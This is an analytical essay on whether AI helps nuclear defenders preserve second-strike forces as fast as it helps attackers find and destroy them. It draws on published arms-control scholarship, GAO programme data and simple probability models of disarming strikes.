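# Can Defenders' AI Improve Nuclear Countermeasures as Fast as Attackers' AI Improves Counterforce?

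## The forces, the attack and the claim that defenders keep pace

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first strike. Deterrence between nuclear states depends on it. However many weapons a government owns, it has little to gain by attacking first if it expects a devastating reply, but it may be tempted to do so in a crisis if it expects a weak reply or none. Counterforce means attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command, as opposed to its cities. A counterforce attack that left the victim unable to retaliate would be a disarming strike, once called a "splendid" first strike, and no state has attempted one.

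Part of the reason is physical. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a symposium paper from December 2023, Press points out that nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, so destructive that missing even a few could be catastrophic, and easy to deliver because missile defences let some through. Artificial intelligence could make them harder to hide and deliver by speeding up the search for hidden weapons and the interception of missiles. It could also help the threatened state hide its weapons better, build more convincing decoys or design missiles that evade interceptors. It is unclear whether the threatened state would gain as quickly as the attacker.

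From here on, "attacker" means the state seeking the ability to disarm its rival, and "defender" means the state trying to keep its ability to retaliate, regardless of which state started the quarrel.

### How nuclear forces survive

A missile silo is a reinforced underground shaft whose location is known, so it has to rely on its strength to protect the missile. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent*, an advocate's account of the American arsenal, argues that silos are worth keeping partly because an attacker would have to use several powerful warheads on each one. A silo may also be empty by the time those warheads land, because the United States keeps the option of launching on warning, which means firing its land-based missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before it arrives. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran,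 2024) notes that analysts assume Russia does too.

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not, largely because voters would object to nuclear missiles on the highway. The truck cannot withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, so it survives by moving between hiding places, often at night or under cloud. An attacking ballistic missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and by then the truck may have left the place where it was seen.

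Submarines at sea are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the ocean distorts sound and adds noise, and engineers design the boats to be quiet. Nuclear submarines are so hard for one another to detect that some have collided underwater. A submarine in port has none of this protection. Britain relies on submarines alone for its nuclear force. They also carry most deployed American warheads. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that in September 2022, submarine missiles held 981 of the 1,420 warheads attributed to American forces under New START, the treaty with Russia whose limits ended in February 2026.

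Bombers sit on known airfields, where they are easy to destroy. They survive by dispersing to other fields in a crisis or by taking off on warning, and their crews can turn back if the alarm proves false.

A state that owns several of these forces gets more than the sum of their protections, because the attacker must hit hardened targets precisely and track moving ones at nearly the same time. Press adds that a campaign against mobile forces may take a while, and that its opening moves would warn everyone else.

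### Three ways to defeat a second strike

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, described three ways an attacker can block nuclear retaliation. It can destroy the defender's weapons before they fire, cut their command so that surviving crews never receive an order, or shoot down what the defender launches.

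Attacking command and control is the least familiar route. The American nuclear command and control network consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, technological change over the past few decades has made nuclear arsenals, and especially such networks, less survivable. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might only delay the order to retaliate, but even that could give the attacker time to hunt the remaining launchers and submarines.

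Some simple bookkeeping shows how the routes combine. Let N be the number of warheads the defender owns, s the share that survives the first strike, c the share that still receives an order to fire, and p the share that gets past the interceptors. The number that arrives is

R = N × s × c × p.

Each route pushes down one of the last three terms, and R cannot distinguish between a warhead burned in its silo and one shot down over the ocean. That is why missile interceptors belong to the attacker here, even though their owner calls them defences and may have bought them with some smaller enemy in mind. (Writers on missile defence usually use the two words the other way round.)

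The terms are interdependent, which makes interceptors more valuable after a first strike than before one. In a hypothetical example, an attacker with 40 interceptors that fires two at each incoming warhead can engage 20 warheads. That hardly matters against a full salvo of 300. But if a first strike has already destroyed 95 per cent of the 300, only 15 are left, and the interceptors can engage every one. Press describes the interceptors' role as "mopping up" the few weapons that survive.

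Both sides affect every term in the formula. Leitenberg (2026) objects to describing a state as simply having or lacking a given amount of counterforce capability, because the result of an attack depends on how the target has hardened and dispersed its forces, how accurate the attacking weapons are, and whether the target waits to be hit.

Defenders can therefore work on every term. They can hide weapons with tunnels, nets over roads or quieter propellers. They can deceive the attacker with decoys, false radio traffic or launchers disguised as ordinary lorries, which create too many possible locations. Hardening lets a weapon or a command post survive a near miss. Adding weapons raises N, so the same percentage loss leaves more behind. New delivery systems raise p. Hypersonic glide vehicles, for instance, fly too low for the interceptors the United States has built to hit warheads in space.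 New launch rules can let missiles leave before they are struck, or let commanders retaliate after the capital is destroyed, but with some added risk of accident. The attacker can answer any of these with a counter-countermeasure, such as a sensor that tells decoys from launchers, and defenders can then respond in turn.

### Whether survivability is eroding

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case for the attacker in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), arguing that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists three traditional protections: hardening, concealment and redundancy. Better accuracy weakens hardening, better sensing weakens concealment, and arms cuts since the Cold War have reduced redundancy.

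They estimate that greater accuracy raised the chance of one warhead from an American submarine missile destroying a hardened silo from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent in 2017. For land-based missiles, Press calculates that two warheads aimed at one Russian silo had roughly a 79 per cent chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance now. This change is larger than it looks, because what matters is how many silos survive. In an attack on 200 silos, that number falls from about 42 to about 8. Press also argues that planners can now aim three or more warheads at one silo, since greater accuracy reduces the danger that the first explosion wrecks the warheads behind it. If each warhead's chance of success is independent of the others, 96 per cent for two implies 80 per cent for one, and three would leave fewer than 2 silos in 200.

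These unclassified calculations assume that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. Within that limit they are persuasive, but the gains owe little to AI. They came from better gyroscopes, guidance and fuzes, and most predate modern machine learning. AI matters mainly to the sensing half of the thesis, where the evidence is weaker. Press lists new platforms, new kinds of signal, better resolution, more computing power and algorithms that pick moving targets out of noise, but he gives no comparable probability for finding a launcher or a submarine. He describes the accuracy revolution as "already here" and says the sensing revolution "is unfolding".

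Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle*, retells the standard cautionary tale about sensing, the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991. Coalition aircraft made roughly 1,500 strikes in 43 days, and their crews reported destroying about eighty launchers, but the official survey afterwards could not confirm any. Most, perhaps all, of what the crews hit was decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers to a sensor. Lieber and Press start from the same war but argue that American forces would now have radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and much faster processing. Both readings are fair, but the 1991 hunt doesn't show which side has improved more since.

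Other critics attack the least documented parts of the thesis. In *New Era or New Error* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are vulnerable. Tom Stefanick, cited by Winter-Levy, expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least twenty years. RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may increase the fog of war rather than reduce it, according to the summary in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Fetter and Sankaran expect that a capable state could counter persistent surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception, but they doubt that governments will find this sufficient without also building more weapons.

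The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Press himself holds that a state can keep a robust deterrent, without launching on warning or greatly enlarging its arsenal, if it fields diverse forces and takes care. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that countermeasures exist, but they disagree about whether defenders will adopt enough of them soon enough. For Winter-Levy, the question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt.

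### The claim as an argument

Someone who believes that defenders will keep pace needs something like the following.

1. AI shortens the attacker's work and the defender's work by a similar factor.
2. The two sides must meet comparable standards of success.
3. For each kind of nuclear force there is a countermeasure that AI can improve.
4. The defender learns in time what it must counter.
5. The defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's.

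Therefore defenders' AI improves nuclear countermeasures about as fast as attackers' AI improves counterforce.

Premises 1 and 5 are easy to confuse. Premise 5 is that both states have equally good AI. Premise 1 is that the same AI would speed up the defender's work, such as designing a decoy, as much as the attacker's, such as designing a sensor to see through it. Premise 3 is that the defender has something to apply its AI to, premise 4 is that it starts in time, and premise 2 is that equal progress means equal success.

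The argument fails if any of the five premises is false, but that alone does not show which side benefits. Premise 1 could fail in either side's favour. An attacker that already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read might gain a great deal from software alone, while the defender must still dig tunnels and train crews. With interceptors, the attacker has the heavier burden, because a missile-defence network takes years to build and an extra decoy often costs the defender much less than an extra interceptor costs the attacker.

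Premise 2 looks false as stated, mostly in ways that help the defender. Loss observes that even one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage, so an attacker needs a nearly perfect strike. But he also warns that a leader who believes a nuclear attack is imminent might settle for a "good enough" strike to limit the damage.

If a force had no countermeasures left, premise 3 would be false in a way that favours the attacker. Silos are the obvious candidate, since AI cannot make them mobile. But the premise can also be false without helping the attacker. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit, so their owners do not need AI to improve them.

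On premise 4, Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a breakthrough in tracking can turn a state's safest force into its most exposed one without the state noticing. The Soviet Union often did not know how vulnerable its submarines were. Fetter and Sankaran note that an attacker may also be unsure whether its algorithms would work in a war, because the defender may never exercise its full set of countermeasures in peacetime.

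On premise 5, Pimpale (2026) fears in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could break the balance. But the defender might equally have that lead. The lead might also matter less than expected where the countermeasure is a net over a road or a faster truck, since neither requires advanced AI.

Whether a defender can retaliate depends on where it starts as well as on how fast each side improves. A defender with a large and varied arsenal can fall behind for years and still be able to retaliate. One whose arsenal was vulnerable from the start, as Press says China's was for years, could keep pace and still lack a secure second strike.

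## Measuring the race: design time, building time and the wait for a countermeasure

Premise 1 is that AI shortens both sides' work by a similar factor. Testing it requires separating the work AI can speed up from the work it can't, and then asking how long the defender stays exposed.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy measures both AI progress and the threatened states' adaptation in calendar time. If the states adapt more slowly than AI progress turns into military advantage, the attacker's new capability enters service before the defender's countermeasure, leaving a window of vulnerability. This could happen because AI progress is very fast, or because progress is ordinary and the bureaucracy is slow. In his historical example of slow adaptation, which draws on an account by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, the Soviet Union was late to make its submarines quieter and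 change how it used them between the 1960s and the 1980s. For a time the US Navy tracked them better than most people realise, though never well enough for a disarming strike.

Winter-Levy adds that states rarely adopt a technology as fast as it appears, because they have to test it, rewrite doctrine and change how their bureaucracies work. These steps slow the attacker as well as the defender.

### A formula for the window

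Every weapon and every countermeasure takes two kinds of time. Design time is the time spent on research, engineering and software before anyone produces anything in quantity. Building time is the time spent on production, testing, installation and training before the system enters service. As a first approximation, suppose AI divides design time by some factor and leaves building time alone. Counting in years from the day the attacker starts work,

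window = (date the defender learns + its design time ÷ AI speed-up + its building time) − (attacker's design time ÷ AI speed-up + attacker's building time).

The first bracket is the date the countermeasure enters service, and the second is the date the attacker's capability does. If the result is negative, the defender is ready first by that margin and there is no window of vulnerability.

Two invented cases show how the formula behaves. The durations are illustrative, and AI speeds up design tenfold for both sides.

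In case A the attacker builds a network of radar satellites to find mobile launchers, which takes 4 years to design and 4 to build. The defender learns of the network when the attacker finishes the design, and answers with decoys that take 2 years to design and 1 to build. Four years is a realistic building time for such a network. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the US Space Development Agency signed agreements for its third batch of missile-tracking satellites in December 2025 and aims to begin launching them between April and June 2029.

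In case B, the attacker writes software that picks submarines out of data it already collects. The software takes 3 years to design and 0.2 years to install. Nothing new appears in orbit or at sea, so the defender learns of the software only a year after it enters service. One possible answer is a quieter class of submarine, which takes 5 years to design and 7 years to build. Another is a quick fix, such as new patrol routes and an acoustic decoy, which takes half a year to design and 1 year to build.

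The US Navy originally allowed 84 months, or seven years, to build the first Columbia-class missile submarine, counted from the formal start of construction, according to Defense Daily. Defense One (2023) reports that the previous first-of-class boat, the much smaller USS Virginia, took 88 months. The Columbia's formal deadline was October 2027, but the Navy now expects delivery in March 2029, according to GAO, which would bring the building time to roughly eight and a half years.

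| Case | AI speed-up in design | Attacker's capability in service | Defender learns | Countermeasure in service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: satellites against decoys | none | year 8 | year 4 | year 7 | margin of 1 year |
| A: satellites against decoys | tenfold | year 4.4 | year 0.4 | year 1.6 | margin of 2.8 years |
| B: software against a quieter submarine | none | year 3.2 | year 4.2 | year 16.2 | window of 13 years |
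| B: software against a quieter submarine | tenfold | year 0.5 | year 1.5 | year 9 | window of 8.5 years |
| B: software against a quick fix | none | year 3.2 | year 4.2 | year 5.7 | window of 2.5 years |
| B: software against a quick fix | tenfold | year 0.5 | year 1.5 | year 2.55 | window of about 2 years |

In all three pairings, AI that is equally good on both sides leaves the defender better off by this measure, because the defender starts when the attacker's project reaches a certain milestone. If AI speeds up the attacker's design, the defender starts earlier by the same amount, and the two effects cancel. The defender's net gain is the design time it saves on its countermeasure, which is 1.8 years for the decoys, 4.5 years for the submarine and less than half a year for the quick fix.

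However, the window in case B opens after six months instead of more than three years, so a defender already planning improvements has much less time to finish them.

The result also depends on the defender learning of the attacker's project sooner when that project moves faster. If the defender in case A still learns of it only in year 4, perhaps because its intelligence service relies on annual budget documents, the satellites arrive in year 4.4 and the decoys in year 5.2. AI has then turned a margin of one year into a window of almost ten months. If the defender instead knows about the network from the first day, its margin shrinks from 5 years to 3.2, because AI saves the attacker more design time than it saves the defender.

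### Amdahl's law

A tenfold speed-up in design does surprisingly little for the submarine. The whole project drops from 12 years to 7.5, which is only 1.6 times faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers: speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. If a share f of the work goes s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

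1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

If design is 40 per cent of the work and becomes ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6. Even if design took no time, the factor would be only 1.67, so the first tenfold gain provides most of the possible benefit.

Software projects run into the same limit. In *Academia x Industry*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found from a 2019 study of 5,928 Microsoft developers that coding, fixing bugs, testing, code review and documentation took up about 44 per cent of the developers' time. Doing all of that ten times faster would make them only 1.66 times as productive, because meetings, email and other tasks fill the rest. No comparable data exist for chip design, the paper's subject, but Lee and colleagues expect a similar pattern there.

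This makes the assumptions about the attacker in case B look optimistic, since design is 94 per cent of the attacker's project and AI speeds up every hour of it. Military software can also take far longer than three years. GAO reports that the new control system for the GPS satellites had been in development for over 13 years and had cost more than $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

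Under this law, the attacker's submarine-finding software in the illustrative projects enters service 6.4 times sooner, the decoys 2.5 times, the satellites 1.8 times, the new submarine 1.6 times and the quick fix 1.4 times. Because these factors differ, premise 1 is false as stated, even if AI is exactly as good at designing a decoy as at designing a satellite. AI speeds up a project more when design takes up a larger share of its time, which favors the defender in case A and the attacker in case B.

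*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a paper on hardware design, points out that the law treats a project as a single line of tasks, each starting when the last one ends, whereas real projects run many tasks at once. Their finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must each wait for the one before. Speeding up a task outside that chain saves no time, and neither does finishing a drawing early if it then waits for the same test slot. But a team that can overlap design with checking may finish sooner even if the total work stays the same.

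### How much faster hardware has become

Programmers already report large time savings on whole projects. One participant in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI has let developers do, reported completing "a yearly project in 2 months", from first plan to release, though this is a single person's estimate.

Hardware companies report much bigger speedups for much smaller pieces of work. GE Aerospace (2026) says its AI application produces hundreds of preliminary designs for a hypersonic ramjet, a jet engine for very high speeds, in seconds instead of months. Northrop Grumman and the software firm Flexcompute can predict how a thruster's exhaust will affect nearby spacecraft in seconds instead of days, according to ASDNews (2026). These figures come from the companies, and there is little reason to doubt them for single steps, but they don't measure how much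 sooner an engine or a spacecraft will fly.

The gap is easiest to see in a small product. The start-up Atlas Motion told Koetsier, in *Defence startup*, that AI had cut the time to design a custom electric motor from two months to about 20 minutes, and that moving the design into production takes six weeks. If production took six weeks before as well, making design several thousand times faster made the whole process only 2.4 times faster, cutting it from about 102 days to 42. The company is promoting its own product, but even by its own figures, production takes up almost all the remaining time.

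Chip design shows the same pattern. Wang collects manufacturers' claims of tenfold to fiftyfold gains on particular design and checking tasks, but warns against multiplying them together. In his hypothetical calculation, AI makes a chip project that runs from specification to a tested device between 1.16 and 2 times faster, and a reusable block of chip design, which needs no manufacturing, between 1.27 and 3 times faster. Fabrication took about 12 weeks on average in 2021, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. AI also helps with fabrication, for example by computing the masks that print the circuits, but the factory still has to process the wafers.

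MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes the closest thing to a test of a complete hardware project, a 2026 competition in which seven teams had four weeks to design, make and test a small jet engine. The 31 undergraduates, many with no experience of such engines, had almost unlimited access to leading AI models. Two teams got as far as a full engine test. One had used AI heavily to compare designs, and its engine ignited but then seized when the rotor rubbed against its housing. The winning team had mostly resisted using AI and relied on members who already knew the field. Suppliers found through AI searches were not interested in meeting the teams' tight schedule, so the parts came from firms the students already knew.

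Zolti Spakovszky, who directs the university's gas turbine laboratory, concluded that AI can substantially speed up this kind of engineering but that manufacturing "remained the fundamental rate-limiting step". The competition had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show how much faster AI made the work. It suggests that when novices can produce a workable engine design within weeks, their next problem is getting the parts made.

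AI has also begun to shorten some of the work in building time. ESA's *Artificial intelligence in manufacturing rocket parts* reports that automatic inspection of weld seams cut the analysis time by 95 per cent. Edwards Air Force Base's *From weeks to minutes* (2026) reports that an AI tool has cut the time engineers at the US Air Force's main flight-test centre spend drafting and compiling documents. Someone still has to make the weld and fly the aircraft, but by holding building time fixed, the formula somewhat understates how much time AI can save.

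Better design could also shorten building time by avoiding repeat builds. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 per cent of chip projects worked the first time they were manufactured. If AI checking caught more errors before manufacturing, avoiding a second run could save more time than all the gains in drafting speed. Wang offers no evidence that current tools do this. The same reasoning would apply to a satellite or a missile that fails its first test.

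### Where large weapons programmes get stuck

For submarines, satellites and missiles, the best evidence is GAO's record of what delays programmes. It shows which kinds of work AI would have to speed up, though it doesn't measure the effect of AI. The 43 major American programmes that have reached a first usable capability took 132 months on average, or 11 years. The 17 that have not yet done so but have published dates are scheduled to take 149 months on average.

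Much of the recent delay comes from parts, assembly and labour. The first batch of missile-tracking satellites was due to launch 13 months late because of trouble with laser communication terminals, sensors and fitting everything together. Software problems contributed, but officials said they weren't central to the launch date. A separate missile-warning network slipped by eight months, partly because contractors could not get printed circuit boards assembled. American shipyards build about one attack submarine a year, half the Navy's goal, because materials arrive late and experienced workers are scarce.

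Design does hold up some programmes. The Navy's next ocean surveillance ship, which will tow long sonar arrays to listen for submarines, had only about 20 per cent of its functional design complete in January 2026, and the contract requires all of it before construction starts. The first ship is now due in July 2031, four years later than the Navy had planned a year earlier. The programme blames part of its trouble on a shortage of engineering resources. AI could help a great deal here, but the ship counts as an attacker's system in this report because it helps to find submarines.

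The formula leaves out delays caused by lack of money. The US Navy postponed the first purchase of its next class of attack submarine from 2035 to 2040 because of budget limits, and a faster design tool would not restore the earlier date. A defender under threat might find the money sooner, but design and building can't start until a government decides to pay for the countermeasure.

### Whether cheaper weapons arrive sooner

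Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. He supports this with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, which includes finance, legal work and business development, takes 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including factory labour, engineering and purchased parts.

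These shares don't imply a tenfold saving without further assumptions. They must add up to 100 per cent, so the company with the larger research share must have the smaller production share. If AI made all the research and administration ten times cheaper and left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of about 1.8 at one company and 2.6 at the other. Even if research and administration were free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total.

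Pimpale replies that production costs would fall too, because most of the price of a purchased part pays for engineering. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is research and qualification testing, spread over a small number of units. This is a fair point about parts made in small numbers, but a government ordering tens of thousands of satellites or interceptors would already be spreading those costs over many units, so AI would save less on each one. The testing also includes physical trials, which would still be needed even if AI did the engineering.

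Cheaper interceptors would be useful in themselves, but lower costs don't necessarily save time. Replacing half of a company's lawyers makes its rocket cheaper, but the rocket is ready sooner only if contracts were holding it up. A small part of the budget can also delay a whole programme. Software was 3.33 per cent of the cost of the first missile-tracking satellites, yet GAO lists it among the causes of their delay. Lower costs do save time when a state needs large numbers, because the same budget pays for more production lines running in parallel. The attacker can then complete its satellite network sooner, and the defender can put large numbers of decoys on its roads sooner. But extra production lines don't speed up the production and testing of the first satellite.

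*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer essay by Pimpale on the same subject, gives the fastest published estimate, 2 to 5 years from a sufficient AI lead to the ability to disarm a rival. American programmes have averaged 11 years. If the attacker's systems would otherwise take that long, instant design could cut the time to five years only if design took up more than half of it, and to two years only if design took up more than four-fifths. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up research once people could not run the experiments fast enough.

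The 11-year average comes from a slow peacetime purchasing system, and a government in a hurry could move faster even without AI. Five years is therefore conceivable, but two years looks very short for a plan that includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

### When the attacker replies

The formula covers a single round, but a real contest would continue after it. Pimpale argues that an attacker with better AI would develop counter-countermeasures faster than the defender could adapt. The attacker can also outpace the defender when both sides have the same AI, if the attacker's next step is software and the defender's is hardware.

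Suppose the attacker notices the quick fix in case B at once and starts rewriting its software to defeat it. Without AI, the defender is exposed for 2.5 years, then protected for 3.2 while the attacker works on its reply, and then exposed again. Over many rounds it is exposed 44 per cent of the time. If AI makes design ten times faster for both sides, each exposure shortens to about 2 years, but each period of protection shortens to six months, so the defender is exposed 80 per cent of the time. If the attacker instead takes a year to notice each fix, AI raises the share from 37 to 58 per cent.

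These figures assume the attacker's best case, in which new software can always defeat the fix. Some countermeasures remove the signal, leaving the software nothing to detect, so the attacker needs new sensors. If those sensors take as long as the satellites in case A, the defender is protected for 4.4 years instead of six months. The defender could also watch the attacker building the sensors and have its next fix in service before they are ready.

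## How much each side must achieve

A window of vulnerability helps the attacker only if the attacker can destroy enough of the defender's force while the window is open. An attacker that can find 60 of 100 launchers may be well ahead of the defender's countermeasures, but a strike would leave 40 launchers able to retaliate. Premise 2, that the two sides must meet comparable standards of success, therefore matters as much as how fast each side improves.

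### The arithmetic of destroying everything

Suppose the defender has N weapons, each in its own place, and the attacker has the same chance k of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that a hit or miss on one weapon has no bearing on the next, then

chance that nothing survives = k^N.

Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, uses the same formula for the chance that interceptors stop every warhead in an attack. The average number of survivors is N × (1 − k). For a force of 100 weapons, the results are:

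| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that nothing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that misses only one target in a hundred will probably still face retaliation. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying every weapon, it can miss no more than about one in a thousand, or one in two thousand if the defender has 200 weapons. It can miss slightly more if it has interceptors to shoot down some of the weapons that survive.

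This gives the defender some leeway. Even if the defender does nothing, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon must cut its misses sevenfold to have a better-than-even chance of total success, and fiftyfold to have a 90 per cent chance. If the defender does respond, a modest countermeasure can reverse much of the attacker's progress. Lowering the attacker's chance against each weapon from 99 to 95 per cent raises the average number of survivors among 100 weapons from one to five, and cuts the chance of total success from 37 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

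The attacker cut its misses fivefold and the defender multiplied them by five, so the two changes are proportionally the same size. But the defender has an advantage, because adding one new way for an attack to fail is often easier than removing all the existing ones. To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect it, recognise it, track it and hit it. Each step must work about 99.75 per cent of the time for the attack to succeed 99 per cent of the time. If a decoy lowers recognition to 95 per cent, the attacker would still miss one launcher in twenty even if AI made the other three steps perfect.

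Two remarkably successful attacks in 2025 still fell far short of this standard. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports Israel's claim to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, a third of Iran's prewar force, after years of intelligence work and with drones smuggled into the country. Ukraine planned its drone attack on Russian airfields for 18 months and may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. CSIS reasonably takes both attacks as signs that survival is getting harder. But at the same rates, attacks on 100 nuclear weapons would leave about 67 and 30 of them, respectively. Partial success was useful to Israel because Iran's missiles were conventional, so each one it kept Iran from firing reduced the damage.

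### When one flaw exposes a whole force

The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has found a flaw shared by all 100 weapons, which gives it a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If it has not found the flaw, its chance of destroying each one is 90 per cent. The average chance is still about 95 per cent, and the average number of survivors is still about five. But the chance that nothing survives rises from 0.6 per cent to about 48 per cent, because almost all the survivors fall in the cases where the attacker has not found the flaw.

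Such a flaw could be a common signature, a compromised network or a bad procedure. China's mobile missiles have provided examples of common signatures and bad procedures. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist in nuclear strategy, notes that a launch unit for one type of Chinese missile used six vehicles, which made it easier to spot than a single truck. He adds that the missiles could be fired only from sites surveyed in advance, so an attacker that destroyed every site would leave any surviving launchers unable to fire. China also stored most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. Glaser and Fetter (2016) argue that moving the warheads to the missiles in a crisis would probably produce recognisable activity, giving the United States a chance to attack before the force was ready.

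Adding launchers that operate in the same way would do little to solve these problems. AI could make the problems worse, since software trained to recognise one launch unit can search for all similar units. An intruder in a command network might also learn the location of every unit at once. The defender needs different vehicles, routines and networks, so that a discovery about one part of the force does not expose the rest.

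The attacker has shared flaws too. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) examined the fear that 2,000 Soviet warheads could destroy nearly 90 per cent of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. The figure fell to 72 per cent if a quarter of the Soviet weapons failed. After allowing for other uncertainties, they concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident of destroying much more than half the missiles.

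Some of those uncertainties would affect many warheads in the same way. Random errors average out over 2,000 warheads. But an unexpected wind over a missile field, or a mistake in mapping it, would shift every warhead aimed there in the same direction, so these errors would not average out. Missiles are now far more accurate, so the estimates in Bunn and Tsipis are out of date, but the reasoning about shared errors still holds.

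Firing more weapons at each target doesn't fix a shared failure. In a version of the formula that Wilkening gives for interceptors,

chance of destroying a target = (1 − chance of a shared failure) × (1 − (1 − k)^n),

where k is now the chance that one shot succeeds and n is the number of shots. Four shots at 80 per cent each give a 99.8 per cent chance of success. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that something defeats all four, such as a failure to track the target, the result is about 95 per cent, and no number of extra shots can raise it further.

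Such failures can stay hidden for years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, one failed test revealed a battery problem that earlier, easier tests had not exposed and that apparently affected every American homeland interceptor of two types. Intelligence can have the same weakness. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that two seemingly independent sources may share a systematic error. AI could add another such error if one model examines the images of every launcher, because camouflage that hides one launcher from the model may hide them all.

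Shared flaws therefore make both extremes more likely. The attacker might destroy every weapon, or dozens might survive for the same reason. Bunn and Tsipis argue that anyone planning such an attack must consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one. No state can rehearse a disarming strike, so an attacker's leaders would struggle to rule out the survival of dozens of weapons.

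### An estimate for China

The best-known numerical estimates for a real nuclear force come from *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020), which built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and applied it to a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks on China in 2000 and 2010. It found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. CSIS has since used the model to estimate how much of China's force would survive an American strike in 2025 and in 2035.

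China is adding 350 missile silos by the 2030s. CSIS expects none of China's silo missiles to survive an attack today, and no more than two or three in 2035, even if China fills the new silos with missiles that already carry their warheads. CSIS based this calculation on published estimates of American accuracy and silo strength, and assumed that China does not launch on warning. In its text, CSIS describes fully loaded silo fields, but in a note to the accompanying chart it assumes that only half of the missiles have warheads fitted in peacetime. If CSIS used the chart's assumption to produce the 2035 figure, fitting warheads to all of the missiles would roughly double it.

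An older estimate gives a similar range. Glaser and Fetter calculated a 55 to 95 per cent chance that none of China's roughly 20 silo missiles would survive an American first strike, provided that the United States had identified every silo. If the outcomes are independent, that implies a 97.1 to 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each missile. Now that China has built 350 silos, the same performance would leave one to ten missiles on average, with at most a 41 per cent chance of destroying them all, even if the United States had again identified every silo.

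For mobile missiles, CSIS takes its detection probabilities from Wu's study. CSIS assumes that every brigade now deployed or in development will have all its launchers by 2035, that the force will move to underground sites in a crisis, that American surveillance will keep improving and that China will make cautious assumptions about its warheads' reliability. If the force were on high alert, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. In peacetime, very few would survive unless China changes how it disperses them. CSIS expects little from China's bombers or from its submarines, which CSIS considers too noisy.

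These estimates assume that everything the attack needed would be available, and CSIS itself thinks such an attack would still be very difficult. The United States would have to keep perhaps half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia. Half of the 1,420 warheads attributed to American forces in September 2022 is 710. Aiming two at each of 350 Chinese silos would take 700, leaving ten for the mobile launchers and all other targets. Conventional cruise missiles could fill some of the gap, but they lack the range to reach silos deep inside China, and the United States might already have used many of them in the war. It could also load more warheads onto its missiles now that the New START limits have ended.

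That calculation complicates Li and Wu's claim in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (2024) that the survival of China's weapons depends more on American intelligence than on the size of either arsenal. They argue that changing either side's number of warheads by half would make little difference. This is persuasive for mobile missiles, which survive by staying hidden, but less so for silos, whose locations are known and which can use up most of the warheads available for an attack.

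Some dispute that China's position is so weak. In *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, Liu (2020) reports that Wang Xiangsui, a former senior colonel in the Chinese military, believes a vast network of tunnels and other defences guarantees the country's security even in the worst case. Wu had earlier pointed out that an attacker could strike the tunnel entrances and trap the missiles inside.

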